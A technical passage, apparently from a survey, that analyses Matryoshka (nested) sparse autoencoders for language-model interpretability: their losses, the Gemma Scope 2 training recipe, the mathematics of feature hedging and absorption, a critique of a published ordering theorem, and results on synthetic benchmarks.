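$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2 .$$

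Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ largest activations. The weights $\alpha_i$ either all equal 1 or fall from $h$ at the smallest $k$ to 1 at the largest. The selections are nested because the two strongest latents are always among the four strongest.

This loss orders the active latents separately on each input. A "female" latent may come first on one token and fifth on another, whereas the index-based loss puts the same latents first on every input. After training with Zaigrajew and colleagues' design, a user can keep any number of active latents from the full dictionary, or set no limit beyond ReLU, while the index-based design lets a user take a prefix as a smaller dictionary.

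On "Lily", levels at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ again favor absorption, because the unabsorbed dictionary has errors of 1 and 0, while the absorbing one has no error at either level. So although the design improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on the image-and-text model CLIP, those results are not evidence that index-based nesting works or that nesting over $k$ prevents absorption.

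### JumpReLU and the Gemma Scope 2 recipe

With JumpReLU, each latent has its own threshold, so no latent can displace another, even during training. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents.

Neither of the release's two main documents states the exact nested loss. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions only "a version of Matryoshka loss", and the technical paper includes neither a formula nor prefix lengths. *Beyond a Bag of Features* gives a formula alongside its description of these dictionaries, but that formula has an L1 penalty, which the recipe does not use.

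McDougall and colleagues do give the main sparsity penalty, which is quadratic:

$$\lambda \,\frac{2}{L_0^\star} \left( \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star \right)^2 .$$

Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents on the input and $L_0^\star$ is the target. The penalty pushes the number up when it is below the target and down when it is above. In this form, the penalty also discourages the number from varying between inputs, which BatchTopK allows. McDougall and colleagues say that the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the gradient roughly match that of an ordinary L0 penalty when the number of active latents is twice the target. The formula as printed gives a gradient four times as large there, and the two gradients match when the number is 1.25 times the target.

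A quadratic penalty is harder to combine with nesting than an L1 penalty. A trainer can apply an L1 penalty at every level, but a quadratic penalty with the same target at every level would push all prefixes toward the same number of active latents. If the first prefix and the full dictionary both had 32 active latents, the later blocks would have none. The quadratic penalty must therefore either apply only to the full dictionary or have a higher target at each successive level.

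If JumpReLU's sparsity penalty applies only to the full dictionary, every active latent adds the same penalty $c$, whichever block it is in. Under the earlier assumption of perpendicular directions, activating latent $j$ lowers the nested loss when $w_j f_j^2 > c$, so its best threshold is $\sqrt{c/w_j}$. The best threshold for a latent with weight 1 is therefore about 2.2 times that for a latent with weight 5. JumpReLU can learn these separate thresholds, but BatchTopK has to use one cutoff for both. If an L0 penalty were instead applied inside every level, each latent's penalty would also grow with $w_j$, and the best threshold would be the same in every block.

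The recipe's second penalty applies to latents that fire too often. A latent's frequency is the share of inputs in the batch on which it is active, so the approximate gradient that JumpReLU uses for L0 also works for this penalty. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

This penalty may work against the nested loss, which encourages early latents to stay active on all cases of a general feature. If a feature is present on 25% of tokens, like the parent feature in the synthetic data of Chanin and colleagues, a latent that fired every time it was present would exceed the 10% limit. The dictionary would have to split the feature or let other latents absorb part of it. Gemma Scope 2 shows that the two terms can work together at scale, but the technical paper does not separate their effects, so it is unclear how much nesting contributes.

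The remaining settings are fairly conventional. Training uses batches of 4,096 activations, rescaled to a mean squared length of one. It also keeps every decoder direction at length one. All thresholds start at 0.001. The sparsity coefficient rises from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps. Google DeepMind labels the resulting dictionaries by L0 as small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) or big (90 to 150).

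McDougall and colleagues also used the latent order to initialize dictionaries that span several layers, by taking prefixes from the single-layer dictionaries. Because different layers often supplied nearly the same latent, they changed the procedure to skip any latent that closely resembled one already taken from an earlier layer.

### Reviving dead latents

The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the full dictionary's residual, which is often the wrong target for a latent in an early block. Suppose the "female" latent in the first block has died, and later latents for "she", "Lily" and other words together cover all the female words. The full dictionary may reconstruct those words almost perfectly, so its residual contains little of the "female" feature, but the first prefix's reconstruction lacks that feature for all of them. The standard auxiliary loss would train the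 dead latent on whatever rare details the full dictionary still fails to reconstruct, instead of the general feature missing from the first prefix.

The per-level auxiliary loss of *SynthSAEBench* avoids this. For level $\ell$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}^{(\ell)} = s_\ell \,\Big\lVert\, r^{(\ell)} - \sum_{j \in A_\ell} a_j\, d_j \Big\rVert_2^2, \qquad s_\ell = \min\!\left( \frac{|D_\ell|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\, 1 \right).$$

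The set $D_\ell$ contains the dead latents in block $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ contains the $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents in $D_\ell$ with the largest responses $a_j$, or all of $D_\ell$ if it has fewer than $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents. The loss treats the residual $r^{(\ell)}$ as a constant, so it trains the dead latents without changing the live ones.

The usual choice of $k_{\text{aux}}$ is half the input dimension, which is 384 for this benchmark's 768-dimensional data. The prefix lengths are 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, so the scaling factor $s_\ell$ for the first block is at most 1/3, even if all 128 of its latents die, while the larger blocks can reach 1. Setting $k_{\text{aux}}$ separately for each block might work better when the first prefix is short.

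At low L0, where the per-level version helps most, Matryoshka dictionaries had many more dead latents than ordinary BatchTopK ones. The per-level version reduced their number but did not eliminate them. Many of the remaining dead latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

The uneven split of active latents may be part of the reason. In the 36,864-latent Gemma-2-2B dictionary, about 10 of the 34,560 latents after the first block are active per token, so each fires on average about once in 3,500 tokens. A lower L0 would probably make even fewer of them active. A better target for dead latents can make the latents that fire more useful, but it can't increase how many fire per token.

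Researchers have also begun to use a nested auxiliary loss when training on language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) enabled the "Matryoshka auxiliary loss" option of SAELens, a widely used training library, for its Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. However, the benefit that *SynthSAEBench* reports was measured on synthetic data.

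## What the mathematics says about the optimum and the order

The gradient of the nested loss gives the direction in which training moves each latent, but not where the latent ends up. Determining that requires finding the dictionary with the lowest nested loss and the order of its latents. This problem is completely solved for autoencoders without a sparsity rule. The same proof fails at one step for sparse dictionaries, and that step explains why hedging occurs.

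### Without sparsity: principal components in order

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, in decreasing order of how much the data vary along each. The subspace spanned by the first $m$ components reconstructs the data with the smallest squared error of any $m$-dimensional subspace, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem.

A linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU and no sparsity rule, can match PCA's reconstruction. With $d$ latents, ordinary training finds the subspace spanned by the first $d$ principal components, but not their individual directions. Any invertible mixing of the latents gives the same loss, so the individual latents have no fixed meaning.

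Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout removes this freedom. Their proof relies on the best subspaces being nested, so that the best plane contains the best line, and so on. PCA therefore minimizes the error of every prefix at the same time, which also minimizes the weighted sum of those errors. Any other dictionary that achieves the same sum must also minimize every term.

With nesting, a linear autoencoder's full set of latents therefore reconstructs as well as it would have without the shorter prefixes. The level weights also do not affect the optimum, as long as all of them are positive.

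Talukder and colleagues apply the same argument to the sum over every prefix length and calculate the lowest possible loss. With equal weights and variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, it is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{d} (k-1)\,\sigma_k^2 \;+\; d \sum_{k>d} \sigma_k^2 .$$

Component $k$ is missing from the first $k-1$ prefixes, so its variance appears $k-1$ times in the loss. Components beyond the last latent are missing from all $d$ prefixes.

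If no two components have the same variance, the decoder direction of latent $m$ at the optimum must be $u_m$, up to sign and length. The first $m$ latents reproduce the input's projection onto the first $m$ components, and the first $m-1$ latents reproduce its projection onto the first $m-1$. Latent $m$ therefore has to supply the difference, which lies along $u_m$. Rippel and colleagues add the constraint that all decoder directions be perpendicular and have unit length, but by this argument requiring unit length is enough.

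When only some prefix lengths are levels, the comparison fixes only what each block contributes as a whole. Talukder and colleagues point out that the latents inside a block can still rotate among themselves. A linear autoencoder with five levels would therefore have five blocks in a fixed order, with no order among the latents inside each block.

### The best single latent is not part of the best pair

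The latents of a sparse autoencoder can't have negative activations, and only a few can be active at once. Because of these constraints, the best small dictionary isn't always part of the best larger one. An example with two features is enough to show this.

The example comes from *Feature Hedging*. A parent feature with direction $p$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a child feature $c$ on another 10%. The remaining inputs are zero. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. A tied autoencoder, which uses the same direction $d$ to encode and decode, has a single latent and no bias, so its reconstruction is $(d \cdot x)\,d$. With $d$ of length one, the average squared error is

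$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 - d^{\top} M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row and column of $M$ belong to the parent and the second to the child. The off-diagonal entry is the probability that both are present. The best $d$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.430, and it points along

$$p + 0.30\,c .$$

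This direction leaves an error of 0.070, whereas the pure parent direction leaves 0.100. *Feature Hedging* plotted the loss for directions between $p$ and $c$ and also found the minimum between $p$ and $p + c$. Adding an L1 penalty did not visibly move it. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the child is present on three quarters of the parent's inputs, the best direction becomes $p + 0.85\,c$.

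The eigenvector also predicts the outcome of training fairly well. In another experiment in the same paper, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The calculation gives $p + 0.24\,c$, and in the trained latent the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's.

An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct these data perfectly if its decoder directions are $p$ and $c$, or if they are the absorbing pair, $p$ and $p + c$. No pair that includes $p + 0.30\,c$ can do so, because two latents with non-negative activations can only produce vectors in the wedge between their decoder directions. The data lie along $p$ and $p + c$, on either side of $p + 0.30\,c$, so a wedge with that direction as an edge excludes either $p$ or $p + c$.

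A linear autoencoder does not have this problem, because it can subtract the unwanted part of $c$ with a negative activation. In the sparse case, no single dictionary minimizes both the error of the one-latent prefix and the error of the full dictionary. Minimizing the nested loss therefore trades one error against the other, in proportions set by the level weights.

### How far the early latent tilts

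The compromise has a simple formula if the latents fire on the right inputs. Let the short prefix contain only latent 1 and have weight $\beta$, while the full dictionary contains both latents and has weight 1. Latent 1 has direction $p + \varepsilon c$ and fires with strength 1 whenever the parent is present. Latent 2 supplies whatever part of $c$ is still missing when the child is present. Write $q$ for the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child. The average errors over the parent's inputs are

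$$\text{short prefix: } (1-q)\,\varepsilon^2 + q\,(1-\varepsilon)^2, \qquad \text{full dictionary: } (1-q)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

Multiplying the first by $\beta$, adding the second and minimizing over $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta q}{1 + \beta - q} .$$

In the example, $q$ is 1/4, so equal weights give a tilt of 1/7, or about 0.14. The tilt approaches 0.25 as $\beta$ grows. The tied autoencoder reaches 0.30 because its latent also fires more strongly when the child is present. The tilt is zero only if $\beta = 0$, which removes the short prefix from the loss, or if the child never occurs. Hedging is therefore part of the optimum, so longer training or a better optimizer would not remove it. The formula leaves out the sparsity rule, which favors absorption and pushes the early latent's response to the child in the opposite direction.

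The tilt worsens the full dictionary's reconstruction when the parent occurs alone, because latent 1 then adds an unwanted $\varepsilon c$ that latent 2 cannot remove. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *SAE++* that later prefixes inherit errors in early directions because they reuse those directions. Their analysis uses a simplified linear model with perpendicular directions, and they present it as a way nesting can fail rather than a prediction that it will.

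If a parent feature has several children, the early latent tilts toward all of them. When only one child is present, the early latent adds a little of each absent sibling to the reconstruction. The child's own latent can cancel this with small negative components along its siblings' directions, but this spreads the distortion to later latents.

The decoder bias changes the result when the child can also occur without the parent. A bias acts like a latent that is always on, so it can take over part of a missing feature. Write $g(q)$ for the formula above, $q_1$ for the child's frequency when the parent is present, and $q_0$ for its frequency when the parent is absent. The bias then takes on $g(q_0)$ of the child's direction, and latent 1 tilts by

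$$\varepsilon = g(q_1) - g(q_0) .$$

The tilt has the same sign as the correlation between the two features and is zero if they are independent. *Feature Hedging* found this pattern in its one-latent autoencoders. With independent features, the latent learned only its own feature, while the bias learned the other with strength 0.2, equal to that feature's probability. The formula gives the same value for very large $\beta$, when only the short prefix matters.

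A strong L1 penalty removed the tilt for weakly correlated features, because a latent tilted toward the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone. The penalty did not help with a true parent and child, because the child never occurs alone.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar effect when the sparsity limit is too strict, rather than when there are too few latents. In a toy model with five features and an average of 2.0 active features per input, an autoencoder limited to an average of 1.8 active latents mixed correlated features. The sign of the mixing again matched the sign of the correlation, and the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero.

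### What earns a latent an early place

To see what determines the order, take again the simple case of perpendicular decoder directions, in which an active latent removes its squared activation from the error. Averaged over inputs, latent $j$ then lowers the squared error of a prefix by

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}[f_j^2] = P(f_j > 0) \times \mathbb{E}[f_j^2 \mid f_j > 0] ,$$

which is how often the latent fires times its average squared activation when it does. Up to a constant, the nested loss equals $-\sum_j w_j s_j$, where $w_j$ is the cumulative weight. Swapping an earlier latent $i$ with a later latent $j$ raises the loss by $(w_i - w_j)(s_i - s_j)$. Cumulative weights never increase along the dictionary, so the loss is lowest when the latents with the largest error reductions come first.

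Rippel and colleagues similarly decompose the nested objective into a sum of the information gained from each additional unit, with each gain multiplied by that unit's cumulative weight.

When decoder directions overlap, how much a latent reduces the error depends on what the earlier latents already reconstruct. A latent that nearly duplicates an earlier one reduces the error only slightly, however often it fires, so there is little reason to place it early.

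The quantity $s_j$ does not measure how general a feature is. A parent's only advantage is that it is present whenever any of its children is, so it is at least as frequent as each of them. If their magnitudes are equal, the parent reduces the error at least as much as any one child. But the formula squares magnitude and not frequency, so a child that is ten times rarer than its parent can match it with a magnitude only about 3.2 times as large.

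Chanin gives a counterexample in which the child should come before the parent. The parent fires on 30% of inputs with magnitude 2, so its error reduction is $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$. The child fires on 15% with magnitude 10, so its error reduction is $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. Three two-latent dictionaries reconstruct these data perfectly, but their errors differ when the prefix contains only latent 1.

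| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error of the one-latent prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Child | 15 |
| Child | Parent | 1.2 |
| Child, with the parent absorbed | Parent, only when alone | 0.6 |

In this case, the absorbing dictionary has the lowest error and uses the fewest active latents, so the nested loss favors absorption, which it is meant to prevent. Chanin expected training to learn the child first and merge the parent into it, but noted that such extreme magnitudes might never arise in real language models.

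A milder version of the problem occurs even when the features have equal magnitude. Suppose both have magnitude 1. If latent 1 is the parent, the short prefix misses the child on a share $q$ of the parent's inputs. If latent 1 is the absorbing child, the short prefix misses the parent on the other $1 - q$. The absorbing latent is therefore the better first latent when the child accompanies the parent more than half the time. The child's frequency had no effect in the earlier "female" and "Lily" calculation, which assumed that the parent already held the early place.

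Most child features in a language model are probably well below this limit. "Lily" makes up a small fraction of female words, and a single word rarely accounts for half of the words that start with its letter. The risk is greater for a concept with one dominant case.

### A theorem about ordered recovery

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state a theorem that would extend much of the linear result to sparse dictionaries. Their loss uses every prefix length as a level and applies TopK once to the whole dictionary. They assume that each input is a combination of at most $k$ true features, with non-negative activations and decoder directions of length one. They also assume that the spark of the true dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2k$. This ensures that no input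 has two different codes with at most $k$ active features.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, every global minimum of the nested loss recovers all the true features and their activations, sorted from most to least frequent. The hedging example casts doubt on this, because the true dictionary in that example does not minimize the loss. The proof also has a gap at each of its three steps.

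#### The lemma about the full dictionary

The proof begins with a lemma that any dictionary minimizing the nested loss also minimizes the error of the full dictionary. Rippel and colleagues proved the equivalent statement for linear autoencoders.

To prove the lemma, Wang and colleagues suppose that a minimum of the nested loss leaves some residual in the full dictionary. They then tilt the decoder direction of the last latent, $K$, which leaves every shorter prefix unchanged. For a small tilt, the change in the full dictionary's error depends on

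$$v = \sum_i r_i\, y_{K,i} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on input $i$ and $y_{K,i}$ is the last latent's activation. The proof states that $v$ is non-zero because neither the residuals nor the activations are all zero. But a sum of products can be zero even when its factors are not.

At a minimum of the loss, the component of $v$ perpendicular to the last latent's direction is always zero. Because the direction has fixed length, tilting it can reduce the error only through this component, which is zero exactly when the direction is optimal. The last latent enters only the full dictionary's error, so at a minimum its direction must be optimal given everything else. The proof therefore establishes only that the last latent's direction is optimal in this sense, and the other latents can still leave an error.

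Tilting the first latent shows that the lemma is false. At the true dictionary, the derivative of the one-latent prefix's error with respect to the first direction is

$$-2 \sum_{j \geq 2} \mathbb{E}[y_1 y_j]\, d_j .$$

Every feature that occurs together with feature 1 adds a term to this sum. The activations are non-negative, so none of the coefficients can be negative, and longer prefixes add terms of the same sign. Unless the terms cancel, which happens only in special arrangements, tilting the first latent toward the features that occur with feature 1 can lower the short prefix's error.

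The full dictionary has zero error at this point, so its error rises only with the square of the tilt. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, a tilt of 0.1 lowers the short prefix's error from 0.100 to 0.084 and raises the full dictionary's error from 0 to 0.003. A smaller weight on the short prefix makes the best tilt smaller but never zero.

#### Uniqueness and order

The next step of the proof is that a dictionary with zero error must be the true one, apart from the order of its latents. The spark condition does not guarantee this, because it makes the code unique only for a given dictionary, and two different dictionaries can still reconstruct the same data. The "female" and "Lily" example satisfies the condition, yet both the faithful and the absorbing dictionary reconstruct every input perfectly with non-negative activations. To rule out the absorbing dictionary, the data would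 need more varied combinations of features, such as inputs that contain the child without the parent.

In the last step, Wang and colleagues number the true features by frequency and conclude that the learned latents must have the same order, since no other arrangement is sorted by frequency. They do not derive this order from the loss, which sorts latents by error reduction.

Two perpendicular features that never occur together are enough to contradict the theorem. If one appears on 30% of inputs with strength 1 and the other on 15% with strength 2, they reduce the error by 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, so the nested loss is lower when the rarer feature comes first. This example meets every stated assumption and involves neither hedging nor absorption.

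#### What a correct theorem would need

A correct version would need conditions under which the best small dictionaries are part of the best larger ones. This holds if each input contains only one feature, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and the features are sorted by error reduction, with no ties. For any unit decoder direction, the squares of its positive dot products with such features add up to at most 1. One latent therefore can't reduce the error by more than the largest $s_j$, and $\ell$ latents can't reduce it by more than the sum of the $\ell$ largest. The sorted true dictionary reaches these limits at every prefix length, just as PCA does in the linear case.

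These conditions resemble those of a recent result for ordinary sparse autoencoders. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Cui and colleagues proved that these autoencoders recover the true features when the data are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Language model activations are far less sparse than this, since dictionaries trained on them typically use dozens of active latents per token.

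Another way to repair the theorem is to require the full dictionary to have the lowest possible error and use the nested loss only to choose among the dictionaries that achieve it. If the true dictionary is the only one with zero error, apart from reordering, this requirement would rule out hedging, and the nested loss would affect only the order of the latents. The requirement is hard to impose in practice because a real dictionary never reaches zero error and training adjusts all the latents at once.

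Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees rest on idealized assumptions that may not hold for real data. In their experiments, training on every prefix did make the order of latents more consistent between runs. The gaps in the proof do not affect this result, but they mean that no theorem supports it.

### The absorption threshold in HiPACE

*HiPACE* studies the optimum by calculating how strong the sparsity penalty must be before a dictionary loses its child latents. The paper uses "absorption" for this collapse of the children into a shared parent direction, though the term usually means that the parent's latent stops firing.

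The model has a parent direction $v$ and $K$ children. Child $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. Each child occurs independently with the same probability. An input with $k$ active children is therefore $k v$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$. Each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss.

A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent pays $\lambda$ for its one active latent and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent-only dictionary is cheaper when

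$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

With two active children the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with five it is $1.25\alpha^2$.

The proposition about the nested loss applies the firing condition from the earlier worked example to this family. Once the only latent in the shortest prefix points along $v$, a later latent for one of the $r_i$ should fire only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. The threshold falls from $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$ to $\alpha^2$, a drop of $\alpha^2/(k-1)$.

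The paper calls its argument a heuristic and says that the alignment with $v$ needs a further assumption about centering, symmetry or optimization. The eigenvector calculation shows how nearly the assumption holds. For this model, the best single latent points along

$$v + \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i ,$$

which is the average of the $K$ child directions. Centering the data does not change it. The cosine of its angle with $v$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2/K}$. With eight children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.985, so the assumption is nearly right. With two children and $\alpha = 1$, it is only 0.82. The model is also favorable to the assumption because all the children are equally frequent and equally strong. A dominant child would pull the first latent toward itself.

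A lower threshold in this sense does not mean that nesting causes more absorption in the usual sense. *HiPACE* distinguishes the two senses and says that its proposition does not conflict with reports that Matryoshka training reduces absorption. In the "female" and "Lily" calculation, which uses the usual sense, nesting raised the threshold from 0 to $\beta/(1+\beta)$.

*HiPACE* derives the same value, $\alpha^2$, for an ordinary dictionary that contains a parent latent and separate latents for the $r_i$, so the value is also not specific to the nested loss. Such a dictionary has a lower loss than the parent-only one only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. The ordinary loss does not favor it over one latent per child, because the parent latent adds an active latent without improving the reconstruction. The nested loss does favor it, because the short prefix cannot reconstruct anything without the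 parent latent. The proposition assumes this effect of nesting and derives its consequence for the threshold.

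## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the feature directions and can compare them with the ones a dictionary learns. According to the mathematics, a nested dictionary will keep a parent feature's latent active when a child feature is present, but the latent's direction will tilt slightly toward the child's. Small experiments confirm both predictions. In larger experiments, the measured benefit of the nested loss is less consistent.

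### A tree of twenty features

Bussmann and colleagues tested the loss on 20 binary features represented by orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Three of the features are parents with three children each, and the remaining eight have neither parents nor children. A child can occur only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together.

The experiment used an ordinary autoencoder and a nested one, each with 20 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained for 40,000 steps. The nested loss used ten of the random prefixes described earlier for each batch of 200 inputs, with a Pareto exponent of 0.5.

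The ordinary autoencoder showed feature absorption. Its parent latents were inactive whenever a child feature was present, and the child latents' decoder directions overlapped strongly with the parents'. In the nested dictionary, the parent latents stayed active with every child feature, and each decoder direction closely matched one feature.

In an independent replication, the nested dictionary recovered all 20 feature directions and the ordinary one recovered 11. Absorption would leave 11 intact, because the eight childless features and the three parents keep the right decoder directions, even though the parents' latents fire too rarely, while each of the nine children's latents combines child and parent.

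The ordinary dictionary in that replication reconstructed the data perfectly with 0.86 active latents per input, well below the training target of 1.23, the true average. Once the reconstruction error is zero, activating more latents cannot reduce it, so relaxing the sparsity penalty does not raise the number of active latents. The nested dictionary used 1.13 active latents per input and left 2.1% of the variance unexplained.

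Nabeshima found that most runs learned the true features, but in some runs, even on data this simple, a few latents (usually just one) got stuck in a bad state. Nabeshima's first version of the method re-sorted the latents at every batch, moving those with the largest squared activations to the front. Training without this step solved the toy problem about as often.

### The mixing that remains

Even in the successful runs, the learned directions were slightly off. Each parent's direction contained a little of every child, and each child's direction contained a little of its siblings with the opposite sign. The parents' latents also fired somewhat more strongly when a child was present.

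Random sampling of prefixes could have caused the mixing, because a batch may include no prefix that separates a given parent from its child. Nabeshima tested this by training with every possible prefix in every batch. The same mixing appeared in the better of two runs, and in the other the dictionary failed to represent one of the features at all.

Nabeshima attributed this to the hedging derived earlier, in which short prefixes tilt the parent's direction toward its children, and each child's latent then has to cancel the components of its absent siblings that this adds.

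Chanin then tried to reproduce the effect in the simplest possible setup. The data had one parent feature and two child features, all perpendicular and of strength 1. The nested dictionary had fixed levels of 1 and 3 latents instead of sampled ones, and Chanin left out the re-sorting. The mixing appeared again, with the same signs. An ordinary autoencoder with a single latent, trained on the same data, also merged the children into the parent.

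This happens because the shortest prefix has fewer latents than the data have features. The argument for nesting depended on the assumption that a narrow autoencoder would learn a clean parent feature.

Nabeshima's explanation did not cover why the children's directions also had a very small negative component along the parent. This is probably because the parent's latent fires more strongly when a child is present. It then reconstructs too much of the parent feature on those inputs, and the child's latent has to subtract the excess.

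### Whether a tilted parent is an error

Nabeshima was not sure that the parent latent's tilt toward the child features was wrong. Suppose a parent feature has two child features, each present on 40% of the parent's inputs and never together. The inputs then form three clusters: the parent alone, the parent with one child, and the parent with the other. A sensible dictionary might have one latent for all three clusters and one for each cluster, and the general latent would naturally include some of both children.

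The geometry supports this reading. If $p$ is the parent's direction and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the children's, the best single direction for these data is $p + 0.43\,(c_1 + c_2)$. This is nearly the same as the direction of the average of the parent's inputs, $p + 0.40\,(c_1 + c_2)$.

Chanin agreed about the geometry but thought an autoencoder should recover the true features at least in toy data, where they are known and do not overlap. If it can't do that, its results on language models are hard to trust.

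Chanin's standard seems right for a test of recovery, since the experimenter generated the data from $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It is harder to apply to a language model, where researchers observe only the clusters. How much the tilt matters also depends on how the latent is used. A tilted "female" latent can still detect female words, because it fires on all of them. But someone who subtracts its direction from the model's activations will also subtract a little of "Lily" from words that have nothing to do with Lily. The effect may be weaker in practice, because Chanin deliberately made the child features in the toy data common, and many features in language models are probably rarer.

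### What happens to siblings

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used the same tree to compare nested dictionaries with a design of their own based on matching pursuit. Its encoder picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. They changed the feature frequencies so that an average input had 1.36 active features, and trained for 15,000 steps. They also varied how much the directions of features with the same parent overlapped.

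With perpendicular features, the ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries showed absorption. The nested dictionary avoided it when training succeeded, but two of the four runs that Costa and colleagues display failed, perhaps partly because of the shorter training. Even in the successful runs, siblings that should have been perpendicular had negatively correlated directions.

A small tilt is enough to produce a visible correlation of this kind. With these frequencies and two equally weighted levels, the earlier hedging calculation gives a parent direction that contains one seventh of each of its three children's directions. Each child's latent then has to subtract one seventh of each sibling's direction, so the cosine similarity between two children's latents is −0.29 instead of 0.

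When the true siblings overlapped, the ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries kept part of the overlap, while the nested one mostly lost it. Over ten runs at each setting, Costa and colleagues found that nesting tended to preserve the separation between parents and children but to lose the relations among siblings. This seems a drawback for studying how related concepts are arranged. If the directions for different female names overlap in a language model, a nested dictionary may make the names look more distinct than they are.

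Matching pursuit recovered the perpendicular features exactly and did well when siblings overlapped moderately. All the methods got worse when the overlap was very high.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* uses synthetic data at a scale closer to that of a language model. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees with three levels below the root, and every node above the lowest level has four children. The other 5,504 have no parents or children. Siblings never fire on the same input, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. Firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and an average input has 34 active features. Features across the whole set also have weak random correlations.

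The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that a language model has more features than any dictionary trained on it. Two scores measure how well they recover the features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature. It is high only if the latent fires on most of the feature's occurrences and rarely fires without it.

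For the benchmark, five designs were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs of each. The nested dictionaries, which used BatchTopK, had the best MCC and F1 but explained less variance than ordinary BatchTopK or JumpReLU dictionaries. Their scores dropped at low L0, apparently because of the dead latents described earlier.

The best F1 was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels reached 0.974, so the dictionaries missed some of the information in the activations. They also fell well short of fully recovering the directions. When Chanin later trained 35 dictionaries on this benchmark, seven of each design, their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

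Matching pursuit succeeded on the small tree but not on the larger problem. There it explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1, apparently because its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions. A perfect score on the small tree's 20 perpendicular features is therefore weak evidence about larger problems, and so is the nested dictionary's success on that tree.

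The nested dictionaries kept their general lead across different correlations, firing rates and tree depths. The exception was when the strength of each feature varied widely from one input to the next, where plain L1 dictionaries had the best MCC.

The benchmark's design favors nesting because the shortest prefix has exactly 128 latents, one for each of the 128 roots, which are the most general features. The roots are also the most frequent features in the data, and because average strengths differ little between features, learning the roots reduces the error most. The version with deeper trees also has 128 roots. With a language model, nobody knows the right length for the first prefix, so it would be useful to repeat the benchmark with prefixes that don't match the trees.

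### When the features have no hierarchy

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got much worse results from data without trees. They generated 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and the correct average L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction was close enough to it.

When feature frequencies varied widely, the TopK, nested, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none.

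These data contain no parent features for the nested loss to protect, so the experiment can show the loss's drawbacks but not its main benefit. The drawbacks look small next to the effect of the sparsity rule. Compared with the other designs, the nested dictionary missed some of the most frequent features and recovered slightly more of the moderately frequent ones.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained the four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, using the settings from their own experiment. The results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Similarity in the table is the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent.

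| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Similarity, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Similarity, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

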